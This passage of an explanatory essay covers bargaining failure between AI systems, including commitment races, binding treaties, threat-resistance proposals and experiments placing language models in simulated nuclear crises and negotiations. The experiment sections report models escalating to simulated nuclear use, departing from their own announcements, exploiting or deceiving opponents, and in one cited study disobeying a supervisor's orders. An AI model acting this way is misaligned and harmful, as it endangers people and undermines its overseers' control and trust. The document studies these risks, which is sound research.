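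Powell argues that indivisible prizes are really another commitment problem. A war over a holy site is in effect a destructive lottery, which A wins with probability 0.6. The two sides could instead hold a peaceful lottery with the same odds. A could then expect 60 instead of 45, and B 40 instead of 25. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result and can still expect 25 by going to war. The lottery therefore works only if both sides have committed to honour the result.

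### What binding treaties could fix

AI systems might be able to make binding promises that states cannot. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two systems jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. The successor might pursue a mixture of both sides' aims. If the two systems handed over enough power to it, B could no longer go back on the promised 50 units after growing stronger, and the loser of a lottery could no longer start a war.

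A simpler form of commitment relies on source code. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can establish that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. This gives the other player a reason to cooperate that a promise would not, because defection would no longer go unnoticed. If players could also punish each other with something worse than mutual defection, a player might still submit a program that always defects, for fear of meeting one that punishes FairBot but only defects against programs that always defect. Clifton classes this case as implausible.

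As with disclosure, the early period may be the most dangerous. Two systems that don't yet know how to build a trustworthy successor would be in much the same position as human governments. They would also have to agree when to hand over power, and either might worry about being attacked during the handover.

Partial progress in the ability to make binding commitments could make matters worse, because a system that becomes better at binding itself also becomes better at making threats and may make more of them. Clifton reports that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling supports this concern, though outsiders have little basis for judging how large the effect would be. Still, the ability to make binding promises helps only if the parties use it to make compatible ones.

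### Incompatible commitments

Finally, suppose A and B are completely honest, agree that A would win with probability 0.6, and can make any promise binding. They still have to agree on A's share, which could be anywhere between 45 and 75. A thinks it fair to share the benefit of avoiding war equally, so that each side gets 15 units more than it would expect from fighting. That means a 60–40 split. B thinks it fair to share the prize equally, 50–50. Both splits are better than war for both sides. But if A has bound itself to accept no less than 60, and B no less than 50, they will fight.

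Fearon's account leaves out miscoordination because it assumes that the parties will coordinate on a good outcome if one is available. Clifton drops this assumption and adds miscoordination to the list of causes. This raises the question of why a rational agent would commit to a demand that might lead to war.

Suppose, for example, that each side must choose between a modest demand and a firm one before it learns the other's choice. A can bind itself to accept no less than 50 units or no less than 70, and B can do the same at 30 or 50. They share any leftover units equally, but if their demands add up to more than 100, they fight. The table gives A's expected units first.

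| | B demands 30 | B demands 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 50 | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| A demands 70 | 70, 30 | 45, 25 |

A gains 10 units by being firm if B is modest, but loses 5 by being firm if B is firm too. B faces the same payoffs, so this is a game of Chicken. Each should be firm whenever it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other will be modest. If each thinks the other is as likely to be modest as firm, both will be firm, and they will go to war over 20 units although the war will do them 30 units of damage in total.

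Each side has correctly judged the other's strength, honesty and likely losses from conflict, but neither knows what the other will choose, and the other may not have chosen yet. A can inspect B's source code and see any commitment B has already made, but by then it is in A's interest to give way. Each side wants the other to be the one that gives way, so each has a reason to commit before looking at the other's code.

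As in Chicken, if war is more destructive, an agent must be more confident before it chooses to be firm (80% confident here, if each side would lose 50 in a war), but the danger remains. Incompatible commitments are therefore a more plausible cause of a ruinous war than private information or a shift in power. A more destructive war widens the bargaining range, which removes the other two problems but gives the parties more to disagree about.

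Conditional commitments might reduce the danger. Clifton suggests arranging them in levels, so that if the two sides' initial demands clash, they try a second bargaining procedure, and if that fails, a third. A and B might commit to demanding 60 and 50 at the first level but agree at the second to split the difference, giving A 55. They would still need to have chosen compatible second-level procedures, and they might make that choice under the same uncertainty as the first.

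## Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) used the term "commitment race" for a situation in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. A bargainer that waits to see the other side's demand can only react to it. Kokotajlo argued that this could push AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought enough about what they are committing to. He argued that the stakes justified far more thought than anyone had given to the problem, though he did not claim that disaster was the likely result.

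### Why each side wants to be first

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences as both cowards and bullies. When credibly threatened, such an agent considers only whether giving in is now better than refusing, not how the situation came about or whether the threat was malicious, so it usually gives in. It also makes threats whenever it expects the target to give in without retaliating.

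Reputation normally limits this. Even a purely calculating child would refuse to hand over lunch money if doing so once meant losing it every day. But reputation protects an agent less when a single encounter matters more than all the later ones, as it might between systems that could destroy each other.

Among such agents, whoever commits first sets the terms and the others adapt. Each agent also has a reason to wait, because it would choose better commitments if it knew more about the world and the other agents. All of them would benefit if they all waited, but an agent that waits alone lets the others go first. They therefore commit sooner than is good for them as a group. If two of them commit without knowing about each other, their commitments may clash, and by then neither can withdraw.

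Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One regards any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, while the other judges demands by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war, although neither had set out to exploit anyone.

### First to learn, not first on the clock

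Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which agents learn about each other, not the order of dates. Suppose A binds itself on Monday, and B binds itself on Friday without having heard about it. A's four-day lead gives it no advantage in the race, because A's commitment had no influence on B's choice, so the two count as having moved at the same time.

B can even win the race by committing later. If A works out in March that B will lock in a high demand in June, A may lower its own demand in advance, so B's commitment can influence A before B makes it.

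This makes it risky even to think about an opponent. Martín Soto, who has worked on the decision theory behind these races, points out that roughly guessing what the other side will do, or reflecting on its incentives, is already a way of learning about it. An agent that wants to keep its bargaining power may therefore stop thinking and commit, although with a little more thought it might have learned that its opponent was about to do the same.

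### The race in Chicken

In the version of Chicken described earlier, a player gets 5 for Daring while the other Swerves, 3 if both Swerve, 1 for Swerving while the other Dares, and −9 in a crash. Suppose A can irrevocably bind itself to Dare but doesn't know whether B has already done so. Let q be the probability that B has. If B has not, it will see A's commitment and Swerve. If B would also Swerve when neither is bound, A expects, as in the ordinary game, 5 − 14q from binding itself blindly and 3 − 2q from Swerving. Binding itself is better whenever q is below 1/6. If each player thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is already bound, each expects 3.6 from binding itself and 2.8 from Swerving, so both bind themselves and get −9.

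A could look first, then Swerve if B has bound itself and bind itself to Dare if B has not. If q is fixed, this plan is worth 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q, which is better than binding itself without looking at any q above zero. But A's plan may change q. If B learns that A always looks before acting, B can safely bind itself to Dare, and A gets 1.

An agent that expects this to happen compares 5 − 14q with a certain payoff of 1, so it will bind itself blindly whenever q is below 2/7. It accepts up to a 29% chance of a crash, instead of 17%, because it expects to lose the race if it waits.

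### Two successors that each demand 60%

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how this could happen between AI systems. Two systems dispute a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both might lock in their demands and only then discover that these total 120% of the resource.

An escape clause could keep incompatible commitments from leading to conflict, but it would also leave a system open to exploitation. Suppose each system demands 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. If B knows that A will back down, B can demand 90% and leave A with 10%. A may therefore prefer an unconditional demand, and B may prefer one for the same reason.

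The clause would do no harm if B could not learn of it or guess at it before choosing a demand. But the more common such clauses became among sensible agents, the more reason B would have to suspect that A had one. To be safe, a fallback must give the other side no reason to demand more, which is what renegotiation programs are meant to achieve.

### Whether AI systems would be so rash

Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not be as rare among AI systems, because people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which was harmless only because she couldn't commit to it. An AI system might be able to commit to a threat by changing its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against than a person, and care less about its reputation. Besides,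 people do make brutal threats when there is no authority to stop them.

The reply depends on AI systems being able to make commitments that they cannot undo and that others can verify. If their commitments were neither irreversible nor verifiable, they would be in much the same position as people.

Another objection is that a system foolish enough to accept the argument "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other bad arguments, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. The calculation for Chicken supports his caution, because a player who believes q is 10% makes no mistake by committing.

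The assumption that AI systems would care only about consequences is easier to doubt. Many people resist bullies even when resisting leaves them worse off than giving in would, and systems that learn from people might do the same. Kokotajlo has since stressed this himself. An agent can gain less from an aggressive commitment the more often it expects to meet opponents with firm defences against exploitation. But a firm defence is also a commitment, and Kokotajlo's example shows how two such commitments can clash.

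### Updateless decision-making

Some people expect advanced AI systems to escape these races by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.

In the usual illustration, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $1,000, but only if they correctly predict that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent gains nothing by paying, so most agents would refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450 (half of $1,000 minus half of $100). An updateless agent therefore pays, even though it never promised to.

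An agent like this seems able to take time to think while bargaining without weakening its position. If B announces that it will fight unless it gets at least 90%, an updateless A can still do what it would have planned before hearing this, such as refusing to give B more than half. In one version of this approach, A may even use ideas it had not thought of at the start, by asking what a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted.

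DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, grants that this could prevent careless commitments, provided that an agent can really act this way and convince others that it does. If A was heading for a clash only because it had overlooked some impartial way of dividing the resource, an updateless A could still adopt that division. But if A and B are both updateless, each chooses its demand without regard to the other's, because taking the other's demand into account would weaken its position. They are again playing Chicken without looking at each other's moves, and each will Dare if its original beliefs made the other seem likely enough to Swerve. Those beliefs may have been wrong, and the two agents may not have shared them.

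Soto traces the difficulty to a conflict between learning and bargaining power. An agent usually makes better decisions when it knows more, but an opponent can manipulate it if its decisions depend on what the opponent does. A completely updateless agent avoids this manipulation by always acting on its early beliefs, even if it formed them after three seconds of thought.

An agent might try to learn everything and then disregard whatever would weaken its position. Soto replies that its choice of what to disregard would depend on what it had learned, so an opponent could exploit that choice instead. In practice, an agent might find that some subjects are usually safe to study, and could learn about bargaining in general before thinking about any particular rival. Soto accepts that this might work well, but puts the chance that most superintelligences could easily coordinate without falling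 into commitment races at under 50%. Soto presents this estimate only as a judgement about minds that do not exist yet.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a capable agent would not give in to a demand just because the other side committed to it first. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A thinks 50 units would be fair for B, but B has bound itself to demand 60. Yudkowsky proposes that A accept with a probability a little under 5/6. B can then expect slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 units, so it would have done better to ask for 50, however early it committed.

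The right probability depends on what B would get from conflict. Let d be B's demand, f the share that A thinks fair for B, and w the value of conflict to B. B gains nothing by overreaching if A refuses with a probability above

(d − f) / (d − w).

In the example this is 10/60, or one in six. If conflict were so bad for B that w was −100, A would need to refuse only one time in 16. If B could expect 25 units from a war, A would have to refuse two times in seven. Only B's own losses count. A war that mainly hurt bystanders would do little to deter B, so A would have to refuse often.

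If B drops its demand, the policy does no harm. But if B sincerely believes that 60 is fair and refuses to ask for less, A's refusals don't deter it, and the two sides fight one time in six. On average B gets about 50 units and A about 33, so together they lose about 17 of the 100. In the first example, where one system claimed 67 units and the other would allow it only 50, the chance of a fight would be one in four. People might accept such odds in a long series of small deals, where each side can learn the other's standards, but they are very bad odds for a war that could end civilisation.

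The policy is also less effective when some agents always give in. If A makes B only slightly worse off for demanding 60, B will still gain on average as long as a few of the agents it might meet always accept. A could discourage the demand by accepting with probability 3/4 instead of 5/6. B would then expect 45 units from agents like A, and would gain by demanding 60 only if more than a third of the agents it might meet always gave in. But A would then fight one time in four with anyone who sincerely thought 60 was fair.

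Yudkowsky's earlier *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests a way to disagree about fairness without risking a fight. An agent can accept less than it thinks fair for itself, as long as the other side also gets less than the agent thinks fair for it. In his example, two agents would each get 8 if they failed to cooperate. A thinks the fair outcome is 12 for each, while B thinks it is 11 for A and 13 for B. Accepting B's split would reward B for a self-serving idea of fairness. But A can safely agree to 10 for itself and 11 for B, because B then gets less than the 12 it would have had under A's standard. Both still do better than 8.

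Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other considers fair for it, which here means 11 for A and 12 for B. Both would prefer this to 10 and 11. Yudkowsky objected that an agent could then exaggerate its own fair share without losing anything, and would have a reason to do so if there were any chance of meeting an agent that gives in easily. Discouraging exaggeration seems to require some waste.

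Whether B asks for 60 depends on whether it takes A's policy into account, and DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to assume it will. A does not adjust its policy to B's, because that would make A exploitable. B may reason the same way, expect most agents to yield to an unconditional demand, and commit to one before finding out what A would do. The proposal would solve the whole problem only if nearly all powerful agents adopted it and agreed on what was fair.

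DiGiovanni doubts that greater intelligence would bring about this agreement, because the best way to bargain depends on the opponent, and AI systems may have learned to bargain against different ones. But DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because fair demands are acceptable to more kinds of agent and therefore less risky.

### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, accepts that agents should commit before they see each other's commitments but denies that they need to hurry. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) It mainly concerns systems too far apart to communicate, which could learn about each other only by running simulations. Such a system can think for as long as it likes, provided it does not simulate the other until it has committed.

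Each side would then choose a demand that it expected to be compatible with the other's, and commit to a limited punishment if the demands turned out to be incompatible. Suppose both demand 51% of a pie. Each starts with half and destroys whatever the other holds above 49%. Each also destroys half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each round of punishment triggers a smaller one, until both sides are left with 47%, which wastes 6% of the pie but avoids a war.

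The extra punishment is meant to deter an agent from demanding 70% in the hope of meeting someone who wants only 30%. Without it, an agent that guessed wrong could still keep 49%, so it would lose nothing by trying.

The scheme works well only if the two demands total close to 100%. Under the same rule, each side would keep 35% if both demanded 55%, 20% if both demanded 60%, and nothing if both demanded two thirds. According to the post, superintelligences would probably guess each other's demands quite accurately, but this assumes that much of the problem is already solved.

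The author soon doubted the rest of the argument as well. A day after publishing it, the author put the chance that the solution would work at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A might add an exception to its commitment, under which it would yield to any opponent that had made itself immovable before it could have known about the exception. A seems to lose nothing by this, since the exception avoids some fights and cannot have encouraged those opponents to become immovable. But if agents in general reasoned this way, they would benefit from becoming immovable before they could know about such exceptions, and the race would start again. The author still thought the scheme could keep a small clash from growing into a disaster if both sides followed it.

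### A waiting period

Filip Sondej has proposed a protocol that would give agents time to discover that their commitments clash. They would register their commitments in a shared system, perhaps a blockchain or a powerful international body. Each commitment would become binding after a fixed period, and the agent could cancel it before then. Only the agent that registered later could make its decision to cancel depend on the other's decision.

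Suppose A registers a commitment to Dare, and B does the same a second later, before seeing A's. If these commitments had been irrevocable from the start, A and B would have crashed. Under the protocol, B can cancel its commitment if A does not cancel. A keeps its commitment, and B withdraws its own and Swerves.

To prevent a new race to announce a final decision, each side submits its decision in an encrypted form that it can neither change nor reveal until the period is over. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so an agent that leaked its decision to intimidate its rival would let the rival undo it.

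A further rule would let the parties improve on a hasty result. In Sondej's version of Chicken, if A Dares and B Swerves, A gains 10 and B loses 20. B could instead propose that they both stop, with B publicly conceding that A had won and paying A one unit. A would then gain 11 and B would lose only 1.

The protocol would probably avert a war between the two successors, because whichever system registered second would have time to lower its demand. But it would still reward the system that registered first, which would have a reason to demand much more than 60%. The second could also refuse to back down, hoping to frighten the first or gain a reputation for ruthlessness.

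Sondej thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the system, since agents could make binding commitments elsewhere. They might also get around the secrecy rule by paying a trusted intermediary to submit their decisions. Because the protocol ranks commitments by when agents register them, it can do little about a system that predicts its rival's commitment and gives way before either has registered anything.

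### What each side has shown

Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni have shown that good reasoning does not by itself prevent a commitment race. An agent with certain beliefs about its opponent is right to commit itself blindly, and two agents with those beliefs will end up in conflict. Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni have not shown that AI systems are likely to hold such beliefs. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects mainly to how confidently others dismiss the danger.

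Yudkowsky has shown that committing early need not benefit an agent. If others know that an agent refuses unfair demands often enough, they have no reason to make them, however early they commit. But this does not protect the agent from an opponent that commits without considering how the agent will respond, or that sincerely has a different idea of what is fair.

Their disagreement is therefore largely about what AI systems will believe about each other when they first become able to bind themselves, a question that theory cannot settle. Early systems are the greatest worry because they might be able to make irreversible commitments before they can judge well which ones to make.

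## How current AI models behave in simulated conflicts

Researchers can put language models on opposite sides of a dispute and record every move. The results depend heavily on the set-up. In one recent set of simulated crises, nearly every game reached nuclear use, but in an earlier study by the same researcher, models almost never chose to escalate.

### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a simulation called Project Kahn. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

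On every turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do, and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins. A nuclear-level action has a 5% to 15% chance of turning out one to three steps more severe than the model chose, and the opponent cannot tell that this was an accident.

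In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as battlefield nuclear use, and in 16 at least one side went as far as threatening cities. Some of those 20 games may have involved only threats, because the scale ranks a threat against cities above a limited strike. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any model chose, returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up under 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

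The table gives each model's wins against the other two, and the share of its games in which it reached each level.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Battlefield nuclear use | Threats against cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

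GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models. When it faced defeat at a fixed turn, it escalated sharply and usually won. Payne suggests that safety training made the model reluctant to escalate but that enough pressure could overcome this, though he cannot check the explanation from outside OpenAI. Because only some scenarios had deadlines, he also cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other differences between the scenarios.

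Misjudgements like those that cause crashes in Chicken decided some games. One turn before the end of a standoff, Claude was close to total victory. It assessed that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would only stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won.

Models that found each other credible did not always avoid conflict. When two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, their game escalated to nuclear use by turn four and was over by turn seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Each pairing was a single game, but the results fit the theory that credible commitments prevent conflict only if they are compatible.

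All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the other two wars came from the accident rule, which raised GPT-5.2's extreme but lesser actions to the maximum. Those games ended at once, so neither side could respond to the mistake. Payne's main text gives the same account, although some of his footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

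Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about everything he observed. He also expected newer models to replace the models he tested soon, and they have.

### How far the set-up drives the result

Payne's rules leave the players almost nothing to bargain over, because one side's territorial gain is the other's loss and the two sides cannot end a game by agreeing to a settlement. A player who concedes therefore tends to lose territory and gets nothing in return, which makes the simulation a poor test of bargaining failure. Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 variant of the board game Diplomacy, leaves more room for cooperation because players also score by spending on their own people's welfare. Models tested on it in 2023 achieved high joint welfare but were open to exploitation.

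The instructions in Payne's simulation also encourage escalation. In one scenario, they state that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that success requires decisive nuclear action. Gemini's deliberate all-out attack came in that scenario. When Claude explained one of its threats against cities, it cited its assigned role as aggressor and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again.

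The models also receive a description of the leader they are playing. One of the two leaders is described as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so when Gemini called its unpredictability a strategic asset, it was partly playing its assigned role. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style in each role. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that any model would escalate under neutral instructions.

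Models escalate much less in other experimental designs. In Payne's earlier *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models responding to three international disputes in English chose the most aggressive option only once in more than 700 decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to advise states on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in only 1.9% of its answers. These models made single decisions with no opponent to respond, which may explain part of the difference from Payne's games.

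The answers were also unstable, so one run of one prompt is weak evidence of how a model generally behaves. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often after the researchers added sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

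Short instructions can reduce escalation too. In a widely cited 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models by having eight copies of each run rival nations for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated later. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated part of this experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, running each version ten times. When they told the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear actions fell from about six across ten simulations to none. Making the model's output less random also cut the score by up to 48%.

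Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations still achieved their aims. The second limitation matters because all the nations had the same peaceable instructions. GPT-5.2's defeats in the games without deadlines suggest that a cautious system could do badly against an opponent without such instructions.

### What a role-played crisis can show

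Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that war games between language models provide evidence about the models rather than about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This limitation matters less for studying conflict between AI systems, but their explanation of why the models escalate raises another doubt, because a model playing a president may simply be reproducing what it has read. Nuclear strategists write much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie find this explanation plausible but admit that nobody can be sure how much such influences affect the models.

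A model loses nothing when its simulated country is destroyed, and it may treat the exercise as fiction. A system with lasting goals and something real to lose might be more careful than models are in these games, or more ruthless. We therefore can't use the rate of nuclear use in a game to estimate how often AI systems would start real wars.

The experiments are better evidence of what models will do when someone gives them a particular role. The models' sensitivity to prompts matters because AI systems acting for states or companies would also have instructions and objectives. A government that told its system that backing down would be disastrous might get something like the behaviour Payne saw.

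### Deals that models miss

Some experiments include a deal that would benefit everyone. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a language model played three representatives, each trying to get the most for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another chose a single plan, and all three voted on it. In the main experiments, one vote against the plan left every group with a fallback payoff.

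In one game the fallback was worth 41 points to the proposer's group and 42 to each of the others. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51 to the proposer's group, 58 to its own and 60 to the third. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, in the same order. The second representative voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer had passed over a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which would have given its group more than the requested plan and still been better than the fallback for everyone.

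Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese open-weight model, played 60 games like this. Two of the four plans in each game would have benefited everyone, and the representative at risk of a loss asked for one of them every time. Only six games ended in a deal. In the other 54, the proposer offered a plan that hurt one group, and that group's representative vetoed it. A proposer choosing at random would have offered a mutually beneficial plan half the time. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, deals rose from 6 to 31.

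These failures do not fit the standard explanations for why rational agents fight. The payoffs were public, the vote was binding, and the proposer knew it needed all three votes. It failed because it asked too much of an agent that had no reason to accept. More capable models may well stop making this mistake, since simple arithmetic prevented nearly half the failures. But the arithmetic may not have made the proposer think about how the others would vote, because, as Ali notes, it could have succeeded just by picking any plan marked with a three.

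Ali also had GPT-4.1 play 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, each in two versions, and found that the voting rule affected the results. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at some group's expense. Requiring unanimity protected each group from exploitation by giving it a veto, but most games then ended without a deal. Only two offers passed, both of which benefited everyone.

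Ali's games had a short list of options and one final offer, and the same model played every role. Failing to reach a deal was only mildly worse than a good agreement, so the experiments don't show whether models would be more careful if failure were disastrous.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition between AI negotiators that followed prompts written by the entrants. Agents with warmer prompts tended to do better. Dominance could win an agent better terms, but it did not necessarily make a deal more likely. A developer that wanted the best terms for its customers might therefore still choose a dominant agent. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) finds that models use substantially different tactics from people, so experience with human negotiators may be an unreliable guide to how models negotiate.

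### Models that read each other's code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models in games like the one FairBot plays, where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program.

Researchers first tested whether models could understand programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with about 88% of its answers correct. Its accuracy was 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

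Kimi-K2, another Chinese open-weight model, then wrote programs to play against each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies of the model to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. Each of the ten runs had ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match a player could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative players were exploited only moderately.

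The researchers also calculated which types of player would spread if more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative players and populations of deceptive players were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, players that only maximised their own payoff displaced both other types. Readable code therefore made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier study in which transparent agents that learned by trial and error failed to cooperate.

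This is only a limited test of commitment, because a program binds its player for a single match. The Prisoner's Dilemma also doesn't require players to choose between agreements, as Chicken does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add that their experiments involved only two players, who could see all of each other's code, and that models may have learned well-known strategies from their training data.

### Whether stronger models cooperate more

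There is little evidence on how current AI models behave in simulated conflicts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, in which better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour in simulations. Models sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

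Payne's results give some reason to think that skill can make a model a harder bargainer. Claude predicted its opponents' moves most accurately and won the most games. It usually kept its word when little was at stake, but usually went further than it had announced once it moved to nuclear-level actions. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adapt.

Differences in training may matter as much as capability. In an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this badly hurt their scores. Comparing models from different developers therefore cannot isolate the effect of capability. A more informative test would compare weaker and stronger models with similar training, in games where both sides could gain from a deal.

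### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments lets a model commit itself irreversibly, or decide whether to commit before it learns what its opponent has done. The models in Payne's simulation were not bound by their announcements and departed from them about 30% of the time. The results therefore provide almost no direct evidence about commitment races.

They also don't test most proposed ways to avoid conflict, such as inspecting copies, building a joint successor or falling back on a second bargaining procedure.

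Researchers could use existing models to test part of the concern about commitment races. They could give two models the payoffs from Chicken, let each either lock in a choice immediately or look at the other's choice first, and vary how bad the outcome is when both choose Dare and crash. If models often locked in Dare without looking, even as the crash became worse, that would be some evidence for the concern. If they usually looked first, researchers could check whether opponents who knew this would exploit it.

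## Threats and surrogate goals

Most of the remedies discussed so far would help AI systems reach a deal. Another approach is to reduce the harm done when AI systems threaten each other and the threats fail. The main proposal of this kind is the surrogate goal, an added goal that gives threateners something harmless to threaten.

### A threat in numbers

Suppose a threatener demands an asset worth 40 units. If the target refuses, the threatener will do something that costs the target 100 units and costs the threatener 10. The target concedes with probability 0.7. On average, then:

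- the threatener gets 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25
- the target gets −0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −58

The target loses 28 of those 58 units by giving up the asset and the other 30 when the threatener carries out the threat. The threat is worth making if the target concedes more than one time in five.

Once the target has refused, the threatener only loses by carrying out the threat. If both sides knew this and neither had committed itself in advance, the target would always refuse and the threatener would always back down. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) shows how private information changes this. The threatener might gain from carrying out the threat, for example by building a reputation, and the target cannot tell whether it would gain. The target must then choose between a certain loss of 40 if it concedes and a possible loss of 100 if it refuses, so it should concede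 only if it thinks the threatener is more than 40% likely to go ahead. A target that correctly puts the chance at 30% will refuse, and it will suffer the harm three times in ten.

A threatener may also carry out a threat because one side misjudged the other's resolve, or because both sides had already bound themselves, as in a commitment race.

### Never giving in

The target could adopt a policy of never conceding. A threatener that knew this would expect to lose 10 units by making the threat, so it would have no reason to threaten. The target would then keep its asset and avoid the harm, which is better than any outcome it could get with a surrogate goal.

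The policy works only on threateners that know about it, believe it and act on it. The target loses 100 units whenever a threatener goes ahead anyway. On average, the target loses less by never conceding than by conceding 70% of the time if fewer than 58% of threateners would go ahead regardless. But never conceding leads to more executed threats if more than 30% would. Someone who worries mainly about harm to people, and cares little about the asset, might therefore reject the policy even when it reduces the target's average loss.

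Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, adds that threateners lose out when a target makes itself immune to threats, so they have a reason to punish targets that do this. They would aim the punishment at what the target originally cared about, since that is what could deter it from becoming immune. Baumann suggests that the target adopt a surrogate goal before making itself immune, so that any punishment would fall on the surrogate.

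A target could also pay threateners to stay away, but it would have to estimate how much they could otherwise have extorted. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) say that one advantage of surrogate goals is that they don't require this estimate.

### How a surrogate goal works

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. A competitor, Alice, might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. This is the default threat. To give his agent a surrogate goal, Bob would:

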